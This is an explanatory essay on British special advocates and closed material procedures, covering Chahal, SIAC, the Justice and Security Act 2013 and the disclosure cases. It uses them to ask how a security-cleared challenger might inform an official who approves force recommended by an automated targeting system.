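# Special advocates and closed material procedures as models for vetoes over secret evidence

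## What is a special advocate, and why would anyone approving force need one?

A special advocate is a lawyer with security clearance who examines secret evidence in a court case and argues for the interests of the person whose liberty, money or right to stay in the country depends on that evidence. The government and the judge can see it, but the person and their own lawyers cannot. The United Kingdom created the role in 1997 for appeals against deportation on national security grounds and has since extended it to many other kinds of case.

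Officials who approve the use of force can face a related difficulty. Suppose an automated system recommends a strike on a particular man. It uses intercepted calls, location records and an informant's report, all classified, and produces a name, a confidence score and a line or two of justification. One official, the approver, must consent before anyone may fire. The approver is free to refuse but has little basis for doing so. The screen does not show whether the informant had a grudge, whether the phone had changed hands, or whether an analyst left out a report that pointed the other way. Nobody is assigned to argue against the recommendation, and the approver cannot ask the man for his account.

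Courts have worked on a version of this problem for thirty years, in cases where a government will not reveal its evidence for fear of exposing a source or a method. They did not design their solution for automated targeting, and whether it can be adapted to that use depends first on what a special advocate can and cannot do.

### How a closed case works

Closed material is evidence that the court and the government see but the other party and their lawyers do not. Open material is everything that both sides see. In a closed material procedure, or CMP, the court relies on closed material and holds part of the hearing without the other party. Angus McCullough KC, a barrister who has practised as a special advocate for more than twenty years, explains in *The Special Advocate* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2023) that sometimes all the relevant evidence is closed, and people then lose without any idea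 why.

In an invented case, the Home Secretary decides to deport K., a foreign national who runs a garage in Leeds, as a danger to national security. The open evidence against him consists of travel records and photographs of him at a public meeting. The rest is an informant's report that K. handed cash to a member of a banned group in a particular café on 4 March. If K. learned the date and place, he could work out that the informant was the person at the next table. The Home Secretary therefore objects to disclosure, and the report becomes closed material.

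K. already has a solicitor and a barrister. They are his open representatives, who take his instructions and work only with material he may see himself. The Scottish Legal Aid Board's *Closed material procedure under the Justice and Security Act 2013* states that the ordinary solicitor has no role in the closed part of a case. The Attorney General, a government law officer, therefore appoints a special advocate. Once the advocate receives the informant's report, she may not discuss the case with K. unless the court permits it.

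*Justice and Security in the United Kingdom* (Tomkins, 2014) divides the special advocate's work into two parts. She first challenges the secrecy, trying to move as much material as possible from closed to open. If K. has told the police that he eats at that café every week, for example, naming it would betray nobody. Where material must stay closed, she can press for a gist, a summary that is safe to give him. K.'s gist is a single sentence saying that he gave money to a member of a banned group in the spring. His accountant can now show where the garage's cash went. But the gist omits the date, so K. does not think to mention that he spent 4 March in hospital.

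Martin Chamberlain, a former special advocate who is now a High Court judge, described the same predicament in a passage reprinted by UK Human Rights Blog. He wrote that he could not ask a client about an alleged meeting with a terrorist, so if the client had an alibi, neither he nor the court would ever learn of it.

The advocate then protects K.'s interests in the closed hearing, while K. and his open representatives wait outside. She cross-examines the intelligence officer, asking whether anyone paid the informant and whether the informant has named the wrong man before. The Home Secretary must hand over any exculpatory material he knows of, meaning information that weakens his case or helps K.'s, so any record of an earlier mistake should be in the advocate's papers. At the end, the judges give both sides their decision and as much of their reasoning as they safely can. Only the government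 and the special advocate receive the full reasons.

Public interest immunity (PII), an older rule, would have treated the informant's report differently. Under PII, a minister asks the court to exclude sensitive material from the case entirely. The judge reads it privately and weighs the harm of disclosing it against the harm to justice of withholding it, an approach that Tomkins traces to the House of Lords in *Conway v Rimmer* (1968). If the judge decides to withhold the material, neither side can use it. The Home Secretary would have to make the case against K. without the report, and K. would lose anything in it that helped him. Under a CMP, the judges read the report and may rely on it to uphold the deportation. In a deportation appeal of this kind, material stays closed if disclosing it would harm the public interest, and the judges do not weigh that harm against fairness.

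Public interest immunity, which excludes secret material from a case, would be of little use to someone deciding whether to allow force, because without the classified inputs there is no recommendation left to judge. The approver has to rely on secret material or refuse every time, so the closed material procedure, with its security-cleared lawyer, is the closer model.

### *Chahal* and the 1997 Act

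Before 1997 a person in K.'s position had neither a special advocate nor a right of appeal. Karamjit Singh Chahal, an Indian citizen and a leading figure among British Sikhs, had lived in the United Kingdom since 1971. In August 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport him, and the authorities detained him two days later. He had been in prison for six years when the European Court of Human Rights decided his case in *Chahal v. The United Kingdom* (1996).

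The Home Office had told Chahal in outline what it alleged, which was that he directed support for terrorism in Punjab, supplied money and equipment, and helped to plan attacks. It did not give him the evidence or the sources. Chahal denied any part in terrorism. Because the case involved national security, he could go only to an advisory panel, chaired by a Court of Appeal judge, which met in June 1991. He could appear in person, call witnesses and bring a friend, but not a lawyer. The panel advised the Home Secretary in secret, and he was free to ignore the advice. The ordinary courts could review the deportation order that followed in July, but they could not examine the evidence that Chahal was dangerous.

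The British government defended the panel by pointing out that two independent, senior judicial figures had examined all the relevant material, including the sensitive part. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that this gave "some degree of control" but ruled unanimously that Chahal had been denied a court decision on whether his detention was lawful, and an effective remedy against deportation to a country where he feared torture. The judges noted that he had no lawyer before the panel and was given only an outline of the grounds for deporting him. The panel also had no power to decide the case, and its advice was neither binding nor disclosed.

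Two further passages matter for using the model outside a courtroom. The judges required independent scrutiny of the risk of torture, partly because the harm would be irreversible. They added that the scrutiny need not come from a judge, but that the powers and guarantees of whoever carried it out would count in deciding whether it was effective. Both passages concern deportation, not military force, so neither is a precedent for decisions about strikes. Still, whoever approves a strike is also making a decision about irreversible harm, and will seldom be a judge.

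The court accepted that secret evidence may be unavoidable, but cited Canada as proof that a state could protect its sources and still give the individual "a substantial measure of procedural justice". Amnesty International, Liberty and other organisations had told the court that in Canada a Federal Court judge heard the secret evidence in private, and a security-cleared lawyer instructed by the court cross-examined the witnesses in place of the absent applicant.

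They seem to have treated two procedures as one. The cleared lawyers worked for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, which reviewed Canada's intelligence service. *Panel of Special Counsel*, a chapter of a 2007 report by a House of Commons of Canada committee, describes how they questioned intelligence officers in closed session, consulted the excluded person's own lawyers about what to ask, and negotiated a summary of the evidence with the service. It adds that the summaries were often incomplete and unhelpful. In the Federal Court, under Canada's 2002 immigration statute, the judge tested the secret evidence alone, until the Supreme Court of Canada held in *Charkaoui* (2007) that this was unfair. Canada then borrowed from the British scheme it had inspired and legislated for its own special advocates, in a regime that Forcese and Waldman, in *A Bismarckian Moment*, call "potentially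 half-hearted".

Parliament had responded to *Chahal* with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission Act 1997, which replaced the panel with the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a body that hears and decides appeals. Section 6 allows a law officer to appoint a lawyer to represent the appellant's interests in hearings from which the appellant is excluded. That lawyer "shall not be responsible to the person whose interests he is appointed to represent". The section gives the lawyer no title, but the *Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 1998* use the term "special advocate".

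The clause about responsibility is essential to the scheme, though it looks odd. An ordinary lawyer is expected to tell the client anything important to the case, but a special advocate must be able to withhold it. She therefore has no client in the usual sense. The House of Commons of Canada report gives much the same reason for proposing that cleared counsel act in the public interest, not as counsel to the affected party.

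### How the model spread

Parliament soon used the advocates again. The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and section 27 of that Act, which Better Regulation's *Appeal and review* reproduces, applied section 6 to appeals under it. When the detention powers lapsed in March 2005, control orders replaced them, restricting where suspects could live and whom they could meet. Special advocates appeared in those cases too. Tomkins describes how their use then spread to the measures that replaced control orders in 2011, and to challenges to orders freezing the assets of suspected terrorists.

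Employment tribunals also adopted closed hearings. Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer who lost his security clearance in 2006, sued the Home Office for discrimination, and the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the Home Office could defend the claim with closed material. According to a parliamentary committee that Tomkins cites, by 2010 the law allowed special advocates in 21 contexts, and they had appeared in 14 of them. The *Justice and Security Act 2013* then made closed material procedures available in civil litigation generally.

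The stakes have ranged from a job to indefinite detention, but the arrangement has stayed much the same. The government has made a decision or is defending a claim, the advocate argues, and a judge or tribunal rules.

### Access, challenge and veto

Seeing secret evidence, arguing against it and stopping the decision are separate powers, and each can exist without the others. The panel that heard Chahal's case could see the secret file, but it included nobody whose job was to argue his side, and it could not stop the deportation. Special advocates can see the evidence and challenge it, but they cannot veto the decision.

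Under the SIAC rules, a special advocate can challenge the government's secret evidence but cannot veto its use. *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 2003* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2014), a consolidated text that reflects the law at the end of 2013, lets the advocate make submissions, call evidence and cross-examine witnesses in closed session. If she disputes the government's claim that material must stay secret, the Commission must normally hold a hearing, where the government has to justify the claim and the judges rule on it. The judges also decide the appeal itself. The government may not rely on closed material until a law officer has appointed an advocate, but it never needs her agreement. Nor can she stall the case by refusing to take part, because the Commission may go ahead on the material it has if she ignores a direction.

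When the Commission rejects a claim to secrecy, the government may still withhold the material. The Commission can then forbid the government to rely on it or, if the material might have helped the appellant, require the government to make a concession. In principle, a reviewer of an automated recommendation to use force could have a similar power to exclude a doubtful input and ask whether the remaining evidence still justifies force, though this goes well beyond what the rules were written for.

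| Role | Sees the secret evidence | Has the job of arguing against it | Can stop the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open representative | No | Only from open material and any gist | No |
| Advisory panel before 1997 | Yes | No | No |
| Special advocate | Yes | Yes | No |
| SIAC | Yes | No, it judges | Yes, by allowing the appeal |
| Approver in the example above | Conclusion only | No | Yes |

The approver's row is nearly the reverse of the special advocate's, because the approver holds the veto but lacks the means to use it well. Letting the approver read the classified file would help, but one busy official would still be reading only one side's case, much as the panel did in 1991. A cleared challenger, meaning anyone with security clearance whose job is to argue against a decision that rests on secret evidence, would supply the other side's case, and the approver would keep the veto.

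Time is an obvious obstacle. The SIAC rules allow an advocate fourteen days just to concede that material should stay closed, while someone approving a strike may have minutes. Letting the challenger's own objection block the strike would be an even larger change, because no special advocate has that power under the British rules.

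## How does a closed case under the Justice and Security Act 2013 work?

The Justice and Security Act 2013 followed a government defeat in the courts. Several claimants had sued the Security Service (MI5) and other parts of the British state, alleging complicity in their detention and mistreatment by foreign authorities at Guantánamo Bay and elsewhere. The government admitted the detentions but denied liability, and wanted the judge to read a defence that the claimants could not see. No statute provided for a closed hearing in an ordinary damages claim, so the government asked the judges to allow one on their own authority.

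In *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that courts had no common law power to order a closed material procedure in an ordinary civil claim for damages. Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, treated the right to see and answer the other side's evidence as so basic to a fair trial that only Parliament could remove it. He called a closed procedure "the very antithesis" of public interest immunity, which excludes a document from the case, because the side holding a closed document can still rely on it. That side also knows what the document contains, so Lord Dyson expected a power to order closed hearings to favour the side holding the secret evidence.

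The justices agreed that judges could not replace immunity with a closed procedure, according to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of *Al Rawi* (2011). They disagreed over whether a judge could add one after the immunity exercise. Lord Dyson and three colleagues ruled that out too. Lord Mance and Lady Hale would have allowed it to save a claim from collapse if the claimant consented, and Lord Clarke would have gone further.

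### Why the government went to Parliament

The government had settled the *Al Rawi* claims on confidential terms before the Supreme Court heard the appeal, and such settlements were its main reason for legislating. The Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), a review required by the Act and written by the former High Court judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, sets out the reasoning. Ministers argued that they were paying large sums to settle claims that might be false, because the evidence that would defeat them was too secret to use. They also argued that some of the money might reach terrorists and that each payment looked like an admission. In January 2013 the government estimated that there were 20 live damages claims that centred on national security information. It described the choice as "justice through a closed material procedure or no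 justice at all".

Opponents replied that the courts could already use public interest immunity to protect secret documents. Lord Dyson had made a similar point in *Al Rawi*. He accepted that immunity was imperfect, but thought special advocates could improve it by arguing for disclosure during the immunity exercise, without closing the trial. The government's lawyers had cited *Carnduff v Rock* (2001), in which the Court of Appeal threw out a police informer's claim for payment because a fair trial would have exposed police secrets. Lord Dyson answered that nobody had shown the court another case like it. The lawyers had also complained that ministers might have to consider immunity for 140,000 documents, which could take three years, but he did not think a closed procedure would save any of that time.

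The government's stronger argument was that, under public interest immunity, judges would have had to decide these cases without the national security material. Even supporters of immunity accepted that it had never led a court to order the disclosure of such material.

Later cases give limited support to the prediction that closed hearings would replace settlements with verdicts. Ouseley's case list includes more than a dozen damages claims from England and Wales, and none had ended in a judgment on whether the allegations were true. Most had settled. Judges struck out two because the claimants had stopped complying with directions, other claimants withdrew, and a few claims were unfinished. The government settled with a large group of Libyan claimants in 2019, even though judges had already approved closed procedures in most of their cases. A settlement that follows months of work by special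 advocates may be better informed than one that secrecy forces on the government, but the public still doesn't learn whether the allegations were true.

### Asking for a declaration

Three Afghan nationals, whom the courts call K, A and B, brought one of the better documented cases on the list. (This K is not the invented garage owner in Leeds.) They said that they had worked as secret informants for Britain, that the work had put their lives at risk, and that the government should help pay for them to move elsewhere in Afghanistan. The government would neither confirm nor deny that any of them had been an informant. Officials give this answer, often abbreviated to NCND, whether or not the claim is true, because if they denied the false claims, people could infer that the others were true.

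On 22 June 2015 the Defence Secretary applied to the High Court for a declaration under section 6 of the *Justice and Security Act 2013*, and the judge granted it two weeks later. A declaration allows the government to ask for permission to withhold particular material. It does not settle which documents will stay secret or how much of the trial will be closed, and the official notes to the Act call it an "in principle" decision.

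Before making a declaration, the judge must find that a party to the case would have to disclose material whose disclosure would damage national security. This condition is also met if the party would have to disclose the material but for public interest immunity, the ban on using intercepted communications as evidence, or a similar rule. The judge must also find that a declaration serves "the fair and effective administration of justice" in the case. The courts have rejected every claim that a closed procedure can never meet this second requirement because it is inherently unfair. They reason that accepting this argument would defeat the purpose of the Act.

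Courts can use a closed procedure only for material whose disclosure would damage national security. They still use public interest immunity for material whose disclosure would harm diplomatic relations or a police investigation, sometimes in the same case. In two claims about detention in Iraq, for example, the judge allowed a closed procedure for the intelligence and upheld immunity for documents from the Red Cross.

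A minister may apply for a declaration even if the government is not a party to the case. Any party may also apply, including the person suing, and the judge may make a declaration without an application. Most applications come from ministers or the police, although a few claimants in Northern Ireland have applied.

While debating the Bill, Parliament argued over whether the government should have to exhaust public interest immunity before applying for a closed procedure. The Act only requires a minister to have considered claiming immunity before applying. In *Belhaj v Straw* (2017), a High Court judge held that the court does not have to ask whether immunity would have been better. A judge in Northern Ireland had taken a stricter view in *McCafferty* (2016), holding that the court should consider whether the choice was fair. The difference has probably mattered little, because judges usually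 conclude that immunity would remove material they need.

The judge may refuse a declaration even when the conditions are met, but Ouseley found that no judge had done so. Applications have failed for other reasons. In the case of a claimant known as XYZ, the Ministry of Defence had not yet answered one of the allegations, so the judge could not tell whether the ministry's two secret documents would matter to the case. In *Logan*, a claim for wrongful arrest in Northern Ireland, the claim depended on what the arresting officer had believed, and the officer had not known about the secret material.

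The Act does not cover criminal cases. In 2018 the Supreme Court held, by three to two, that this exclusion also rules out a closed procedure when someone challenges a decision not to prosecute (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2018).

Under section 7, the judge must keep the declaration under review and may revoke it at any time. The judge must also review it formally once disclosure is complete, considering everything in the case and not only the sample that supported the application. No judge revoked a declaration in the five years that Ouseley studied. He suggested that the prospect of a review may have affected how both sides approached disclosure. In the case of K, A and B, the formal review came in September 2018, more than three years after the declaration, and the parties agreed to leave it in place.

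### Deciding which documents stay closed

Section 8 governs disclosure, which accounts for much of the special advocate's work. The Attorney General appoints the advocate under section 9, and separate law officers do so in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The advocate is usually appointed early enough to contest the declaration itself. Under section 9 the law officer "may" appoint an advocate but is not required to, though Ouseley found no refusals.

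The detailed procedure is in Part 82 of the Civil Procedure Rules. The ordinary disclosure rules still apply, so the government has to give the advocate all the relevant material, including documents it would prefer not to use. The advocate lists the passages she thinks the government could safely disclose or summarise in a gist, and the government responds to each. The advocate and the government agree on many of them, and the judge rules on the rest. Sometimes they also agree on a question to send to the claimant, worded to point to an issue without revealing the secret behind it.

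As in SIAC, the judge must let the government withhold any document whose disclosure would damage national security, however badly the claimant needs it. The judge must then consider ordering a gist, but the gist must not damage national security either. The main exception comes from the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which in some cases entitles the excluded person to a minimum of information even if disclosing it would damage national security.

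Most of the argument in the Afghan case was about that exception. The advocates received the closed material on 1 September 2015. In 2016 the High Court held that Article 6 did not apply, because the claims did not even arguably concern the claimants' "civil rights". The Court of Appeal disagreed later that year and sent the case back. In 2017 the High Court accepted that Article 6 applied but held that it did not require the fullest disclosure, because the government had not restricted the claimants' liberty or frozen their money. By their own account they had volunteered for secret work, and the court thought they must have understood that secrecy came with it. They also had nothing to add about what internal government policies meant, and the advocate could argue about that without them. The government made some further disclosure, the last of it in August 2018.

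### What happens if the government refuses to disclose

The judge cannot compel the minister to disclose a document, even after deciding that it can safely be disclosed or that Article 6 requires it. If the minister refuses, section 8 provides much the same remedies as the SIAC rules. If the document only supports the government's case, the judge can forbid the government to rely on it. If it might weaken that case or help the claimant, the judge can stop the government from arguing the points the document affects, or require it to concede them. The same powers apply when the government refuses to provide a gist that the judge has ordered.

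An invented case shows why there are two remedies. A ministry is defending a claim for wrongful detention. It holds an informant's report accusing the claimant, and a later memo in which one of its own analysts calls the informant a liar. If the minister withholds the report, the ministry must defend the detention without it. If the minister withholds the memo, a ban on using it would achieve nothing, because the ministry never wanted to use it. The judge can instead require the ministry to concede that its analyst disbelieved the informant.

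In the Afghan case, the High Court explained that a minister who refuses to disclose is not in breach of a court order, but that the judge may then have to ask whether the closed procedure still serves any purpose. The judge could revoke the declaration and return the case to an open trial without the secret material.

The government told Ouseley that it had never withheld material after a judge refused permission, and nobody gave him a counterexample. The sanction may work as a threat, since a minister who could lose a defence has good reason to agree a gist. Ministers may also rarely face the choice, because a judge who accepts that disclosure would do damage must usually let them withhold the document.

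Prosecutors have faced a similar choice in a criminal court. A trial judge ordered the Crown Prosecution Service to disclose material that appeared to undermine its terrorism case against Momen Motasim, and the service dropped the case instead.

If the same sanction applied to decisions about force, the approver would have to disregard any input that an intelligence agency will not let a cleared challenger examine. The agency would then risk the strike not being approved, whereas a government defending a damages claim risks losing money. Neither the Act nor any judgment under it extends the sanction to such decisions, and doing so would require an automated system that could produce a new recommendation with one of its inputs removed.

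### The hearing and the two judgments

At trial, the special advocate can call evidence and cross-examine witnesses only in the closed sessions. The judge may accept evidence that the ordinary rules would exclude. Under Part 82, the advocate can also file a position statement raising points from the closed material that the claimants could not have known to raise, provided it does not contradict their case.

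The final hearing for K, A and B took two days in October 2018, though written evidence and submissions continued until May 2019. The High Court dismissed the claims that year, four years after the declaration, and gave both an open and a closed judgment.

Before the claimants receive the open judgment, the government has five days to object that a passage would damage national security. The special advocate has no equivalent right to argue that something in the closed judgment belongs in the open one, but she can raise the point, and Ouseley writes that judges do consider it.

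The three Afghans had brought a judicial review, a challenge to the lawfulness of an official decision, so the court examined how the government had treated them rather than trying to establish what had happened in Afghanistan. Many closed cases are judicial reviews. In *XH*, a British man challenged the cancellation of his passport, and his special advocate accepted that the closed material gave the Home Secretary enough to suspect him of involvement in extremism. The court could uphold the cancellation on that basis without deciding whether he was involved. Reasonable suspicion would seldom be enough for someone approving a strike, so a challenger in that setting would need to contest the facts more directly than many advocates do under the Act.

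### The official figures

Section 12 requires the government to give Parliament annual figures for applications, declarations, revocations and final judgments. Each reporting year runs from 25 June to 24 June. Ouseley used the early reports. The latest is the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026).

| Reporting years | Applications for a declaration |
|---|---|
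| 2013–14 to 2017–18 | 54 |
| 2018–19 and 2019–20 | About half the earlier yearly number |
| 2020–21 to 2022–23 | At least 16 |
| 2023–24 | At least 22 |
| 2024–25 | 13 |

The two minimum figures are counts from the case list in the 2026 report. The list's numbering has gaps, so some cases have probably dropped off it and the true totals are likely higher. Judges granted most of the 54 early applications, of which 35 were in England and Wales, 19 in Northern Ireland and none in Scotland.

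In 2024–25 judges made 16 declarations and revoked none. The declarations outnumbered that year's applications because seven were made on applications from earlier years. Judges also gave five closed and six open final judgments on the claims, and three closed and three open rulings on whether to allow a closed procedure. Three of the claims had both an open and a closed final judgment, so the number of judgments is not the number of cases.

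Most recent applications arose from disputes about moving Afghans to Britain or letting them stay. These disputes accounted for 11 of the 13 applications in 2024–25 and at least 15 of the 22 in the year before. In the early years, damages claims over British conduct abroad and challenges to passport decisions were more typical. A rise in the total therefore does not show that closed procedures are spreading through the civil courts.

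The reports also do not record how many pages stayed closed, how much closed material the special advocates got disclosed, or whether the closed evidence changed any result. One application can cover dozens of claimants. Since Ouseley recommended more detail, the reports have included a table of cases, but it lists the outcome of many only as "Concluded", without showing who won.

Some entries are hard to reconcile. In 2024–25 the only application recorded as coming from someone "other than the Secretary of State" was made by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a cabinet minister who counts as a Secretary of State under the amended *Justice and Security Act 2013*. For a 2017 application in Gabriel Magee's claim against the Northern Ireland police, Ouseley's list names Magee's own solicitors as the applicant, while the Ministry of Justice report of 2026 names the police.

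The reports have also become slower to appear, although the Act requires each one "as soon as reasonably practicable". Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament, shows that the minister presented the first on 22 July 2014, four weeks after the reporting year ended. The report for 2024–25 took about a year. Ouseley's review covered the five years to June 2018, but the government only announced his appointment in February 2021 and published his findings in November 2022.

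The annual figures cover only the 2013 Act, so they exclude SIAC, the other special regimes, and closed hearings that rest on the courts' common-law powers. The leading authority on those powers is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Haralambous) v Crown Court at St Albans* (2018), which concerned search warrants that magistrates had granted on information the police would not disclose to the person affected. The statute on warrants allowed the magistrates to rely on that information, but no statute expressly allowed the High Court to see it when the person challenged the warrant. According to the Supreme Court's judgment, a High Court judge in a similar case shortly before had decided to proceed without the secret material, while acknowledging that it might decide whether the warrant survived. The Supreme Court held that judicial review "can and must accommodate a closed material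 procedure" if Parliament has authorised one in the court below (quoted in Kingsley Napley, 2018). This lets the reviewing court see what the original decision-maker saw, which it needs to judge whether the decision was sound. The Supreme Court added that the person affected is not always entitled even to a gist. *Al Rawi* still prevents judges from introducing a closed procedure into an ordinary damages claim on their own authority.

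## What can an advocate do without instructions from the person concerned?

Unlike an ordinary lawyer, a special advocate who receives a damaging document cannot show it to the person concerned and ask what happened. Rule 82.11 of the Civil Procedure Rules, which applies to closed cases under the 2013 Act, lets her talk freely with the excluded person and his open representatives until the government serves the closed material on her. After that, in the words of Ouseley's review for the Ministry of Justice, "the shutters come down". She may still speak to the judge, the government's lawyers and the law officer who appointed her, but she needs the court's permission to put a question to the person whose interests she represents. SIAC and the other closed regimes follow much the same rule.

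The excluded person can still send the advocate whatever he likes in writing. She can acknowledge it, but she may not tell him whether it helped or what else to look for. Some cases have two advocates, and one of them can delay reading the closed material so that she can keep talking to the excluded person's side. Her colleague may not tell her what it contains.

### The hospital alibi

K., the invented garage owner from Leeds, was in hospital on 4 March, the day the informant reported that he handed over cash in a café. His advocate knows the date in the report but not that K. was in hospital, and K. has never been told the date.

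Working only from the papers, she asks the intelligence officer how the informant recognised K., and learns that the informant picked him out from a photograph. She presses for K.'s phone records, which place the phone at the garage all afternoon. The officer replies that a man delivering money to a banned group would leave his phone behind. Both points weaken the report a little. The hospital's discharge letter would refute it, but the letter is in a kitchen drawer, and K.'s solicitor has no reason to ask for it.

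The advocate could apply for permission to write to K. She cannot mention 4 March, because the date might identify the informant. But K. already knows from his gist that the allegation concerns the spring, so she might ask him to list everything he did between March and May. She would have to send her draft to the court, which would show it to the Home Secretary. The Home Secretary could object to the content or the wording. If the advocate and the Home Secretary could not agree, the judge would decide, and would have to refuse permission if the question would disclose anything damaging to national security, however much the answer might help K.

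Even a successful request has a drawback, because the government learns from it which part of its case the advocate doubts. An official may then go back to the informant, who may now recall that the meeting took place a week later than first reported.

Lord Bingham, once the senior Law Lord, compared the advocate's task to "taking blind shots at a hidden target". Martin Chamberlain quoted the phrase in the passage about alibis that UK Human Rights Blog reprinted.

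### How often advocates ask

The UK Government's *Justice and Security Green Paper*, which set out the plans for the 2013 Act, acknowledged that special advocates had "only rarely" sought permission to communicate with the person concerned after seeing the closed material, partly because they feared revealing their tactics to the other side.

The government wanted to see every message because an advocate knows her own file but not the investigations connected with it, so a question that looks harmless to her could expose an agent she has never heard of. The Green Paper concluded that only officials familiar with the case could judge the risk. It considered keeping those officials apart from the government's litigation team, so that the litigators would never see the request. But it would be difficult to find people who knew the case well and had no contact with the lawyers running it.

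Something close to that separation now exists in England and Wales. Ouseley describes a confidential channel in which officials outside the litigation team clear messages that have no national security sensitivity. According to the UK Government's response to Ouseley, *Closed material procedure* (2024), an informal agreement of 2016 also lets an advocate send a request directly to the government, without involving a judge if the two sides agree. Officials still check every message. The government promised to propose writing this practice into the rules. An amendment to rule 82.11 took effect on 12 September 2025, and LexisNexis describes it as widening the range of people an advocate may contact.

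Requests seem to have become more common. The government complained to Ouseley that advocates were increasingly using them to try to open up closed material, and that checking them took time. The advocates complained that officials missed a 24-hour target even for routine procedural messages. Ouseley did not decide who was at fault. He also thought the annual reports to Parliament need not record requests, so the reports don't show how many the government or the courts refuse.

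The advocates said that officials often refused to pass on an advocate's general view of the closed evidence, and were more likely to refuse when her view was favourable to the claimant. If so, a claimant deciding whether to settle may hear that the secret evidence looks bad for him but not that it looks weak.

Mediation raises the same difficulty. Ouseley recommended that advocates be allowed to attend and to tell the government's lawyers privately if the lawyers were overstating the closed case. The government declined, saying that mediation generally covers only open matters and that advocates who had read secret papers might reveal something from them. This does not fully answer Ouseley's point that the government negotiates with full knowledge of the closed evidence and the claimant does not. Since most damages claims under the Act have settled, the advocate is often absent from the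 talks that end the case.

### Working from the papers alone

Many closed issues do not depend on what the excluded person knows. An advocate can show that two reports contradict each other, that an analyst has inferred too much from a single source, or that a document does not support its summary. Ouseley thought such checks were often a better guide to reliability than watching a witness under cross-examination. The advocate can also remind the judge that the claimant has had no chance to explain.

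Her power to produce evidence is much weaker. The advocates called it largely illusory, and Ouseley knew of only one case under the Act in which they had used it, to call expert witnesses for the Afghans K, A and B. He knew of no case in which a non-expert had given evidence for a claimant in a closed session. Claimants also have good reason not to give evidence in open court, because the government's barrister may question them with a secret document in mind, and if their answers conflict with it, they may never get the chance to explain why.

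An advocate working only from the papers can therefore show that a report is badly sourced or inconsistent, but will often struggle to show that a consistent report is false. K.'s advocate has that problem because the report about the café is clear and specific, and nothing else in the file contradicts it.

### The minimum that the person must be told

Judges have dealt with this problem mainly by requiring the government to tell the excluded person more, while leaving the restrictions on the advocate in place. In the leading case, *A and Others v United Kingdom* (2009), eleven men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had been detained without trial as suspected terrorists under the 2001 Act. They had special advocates in their appeals to SIAC. The court accepted that an advocate could make up for some of the secrecy by testing the evidence, but held that she could not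 do so usefully unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give her effective instructions. The court gave the example of a man alleged to have attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could give the advocate an alibi even if he never saw the evidence.

The judges then applied this test to nine of the men. Five had received specific allegations, such as meetings with named suspects on particular dates, and the court found that they could have answered them. It held that the procedure had been unfair to the other four. The government had told two of these men little more than that they belonged to extremist groups. It had shown the other two evidence that they had raised or moved money, but had withheld the evidence linking that money to terrorism.

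A few months later, in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), nine Law Lords applied the same principle to control orders, which could confine suspects to their homes for much of the day. They held that the controlled person must be told enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, even if disclosure damages national security. The government could still withhold its sources and the detail of its evidence. If it refused to disclose enough for effective instructions, it could not rely on the closed case and might lose the order.

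The government had argued that if the secret evidence is overwhelming, the suspect has no answer to it and so loses nothing by not hearing it, whereas disclosure might lead to an informant's death. A majority of the Court of Appeal had accepted a version of this argument in 2008.

Lord Phillips, who gave the leading judgment in the House of Lords, replied that judges would often be unable to tell which cases were that strong. The government needed only reasonable suspicion to justify a control order, and a suspicion can rest on facts that have an innocent explanation. He cited Mr Justice Megarry's remark in *John v Rees* that the law is "strewn with examples of open and shut cases which, somehow, were not". The report against K. would look overwhelming to a judge who had never seen the discharge letter.

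Lord Phillips's further reason was that, even if the judge were right about the evidence, people would resent a penalty that nobody would explain to them, and so would their families and friends. He thought the wider public also needed to see justice done rather than take it on trust.

Lord Hoffmann thought the European judges were wrong and their decision might destroy the control order system, but he accepted that the Law Lords had to follow it. After the ruling, the Home Secretary gave up the orders against the three men to avoid disclosing more, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed those orders from the date they were made. But the wider system survived, and courts require the same minimum disclosure under the measures that replaced control orders.

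UK Human Rights Blog's *Extension of secret hearings would be “fundamentally unfair”, say Special Advocates* (2012) reports that 57 special advocates, responding to the Green Paper, wrote that closed procedures remained fundamentally unfair even where the courts required some disclosure. By their estimate, only about 32 of the 69 advocates then on the official list had substantial experience of the role, and almost all of those had signed. The minimum disclosure gives the excluded person the allegation, but he may still need the evidence to show why it is wrong. A man told he is accused of meeting someone in Leeds on 4 March can produce an alibi. If he was there and the dispute is about what he said, he may need to know who reported the conversation.

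### Where the minimum does not apply

Kashif Tariq, the immigration officer who lost his security clearance, asked for the same minimum in his discrimination claim. He already knew the outline of the Home Office's concern. Police had arrested his brother and a cousin in 2006 during an investigation into a suspected plot to attack airliners, and officials feared someone might pressure him to misuse his position. They did not suggest that he had been involved in terrorism.

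In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), the Supreme Court held that Tariq was not entitled to be told more about the secret evidence. Unlike in the earlier cases, his liberty was not at stake. He was seeking compensation in a dispute about security vetting, which depends on secrecy, and the majority thought that a judge and a special advocate could protect him adequately. They also thought that if the Home Office had to provide a gist but could not safely explain its decision, it might be forced to concede an unfounded discrimination claim. Lord Hope wrote that there are "no hard edges in this area of the law", in a passage quoted by the UK Government.

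Lord Kerr, the only dissenter, regarded knowing the case against you as part of a fair trial, whatever the trial is about. The European Court of Human Rights rejected Tariq's complaint in 2018.

In British courts, how much a person must be told therefore depends on the kind of case and what is at stake.

| Type of case | Is the person entitled to the minimum? |
|---|---|
| Detention without trial | Yes |
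| Control orders and the measures that replaced them | Yes |
| Orders freezing a suspect's assets | Yes |
| Disputes over security vetting | No |
| Complaints about secret surveillance | No |
| Deportation appeals in SIAC | No, because Article 6 does not cover them |
| Claims under the 2013 Act | Usually not |

Deportation can affect a person more than a frozen bank account does, but the fair trial guarantee in Article 6 does not apply to it, because European human rights law does not treat immigration decisions as decisions about "civil rights". K. would have had a stronger right to an explanation if the Home Secretary had restricted his movements in Leeds instead of trying to deport him.

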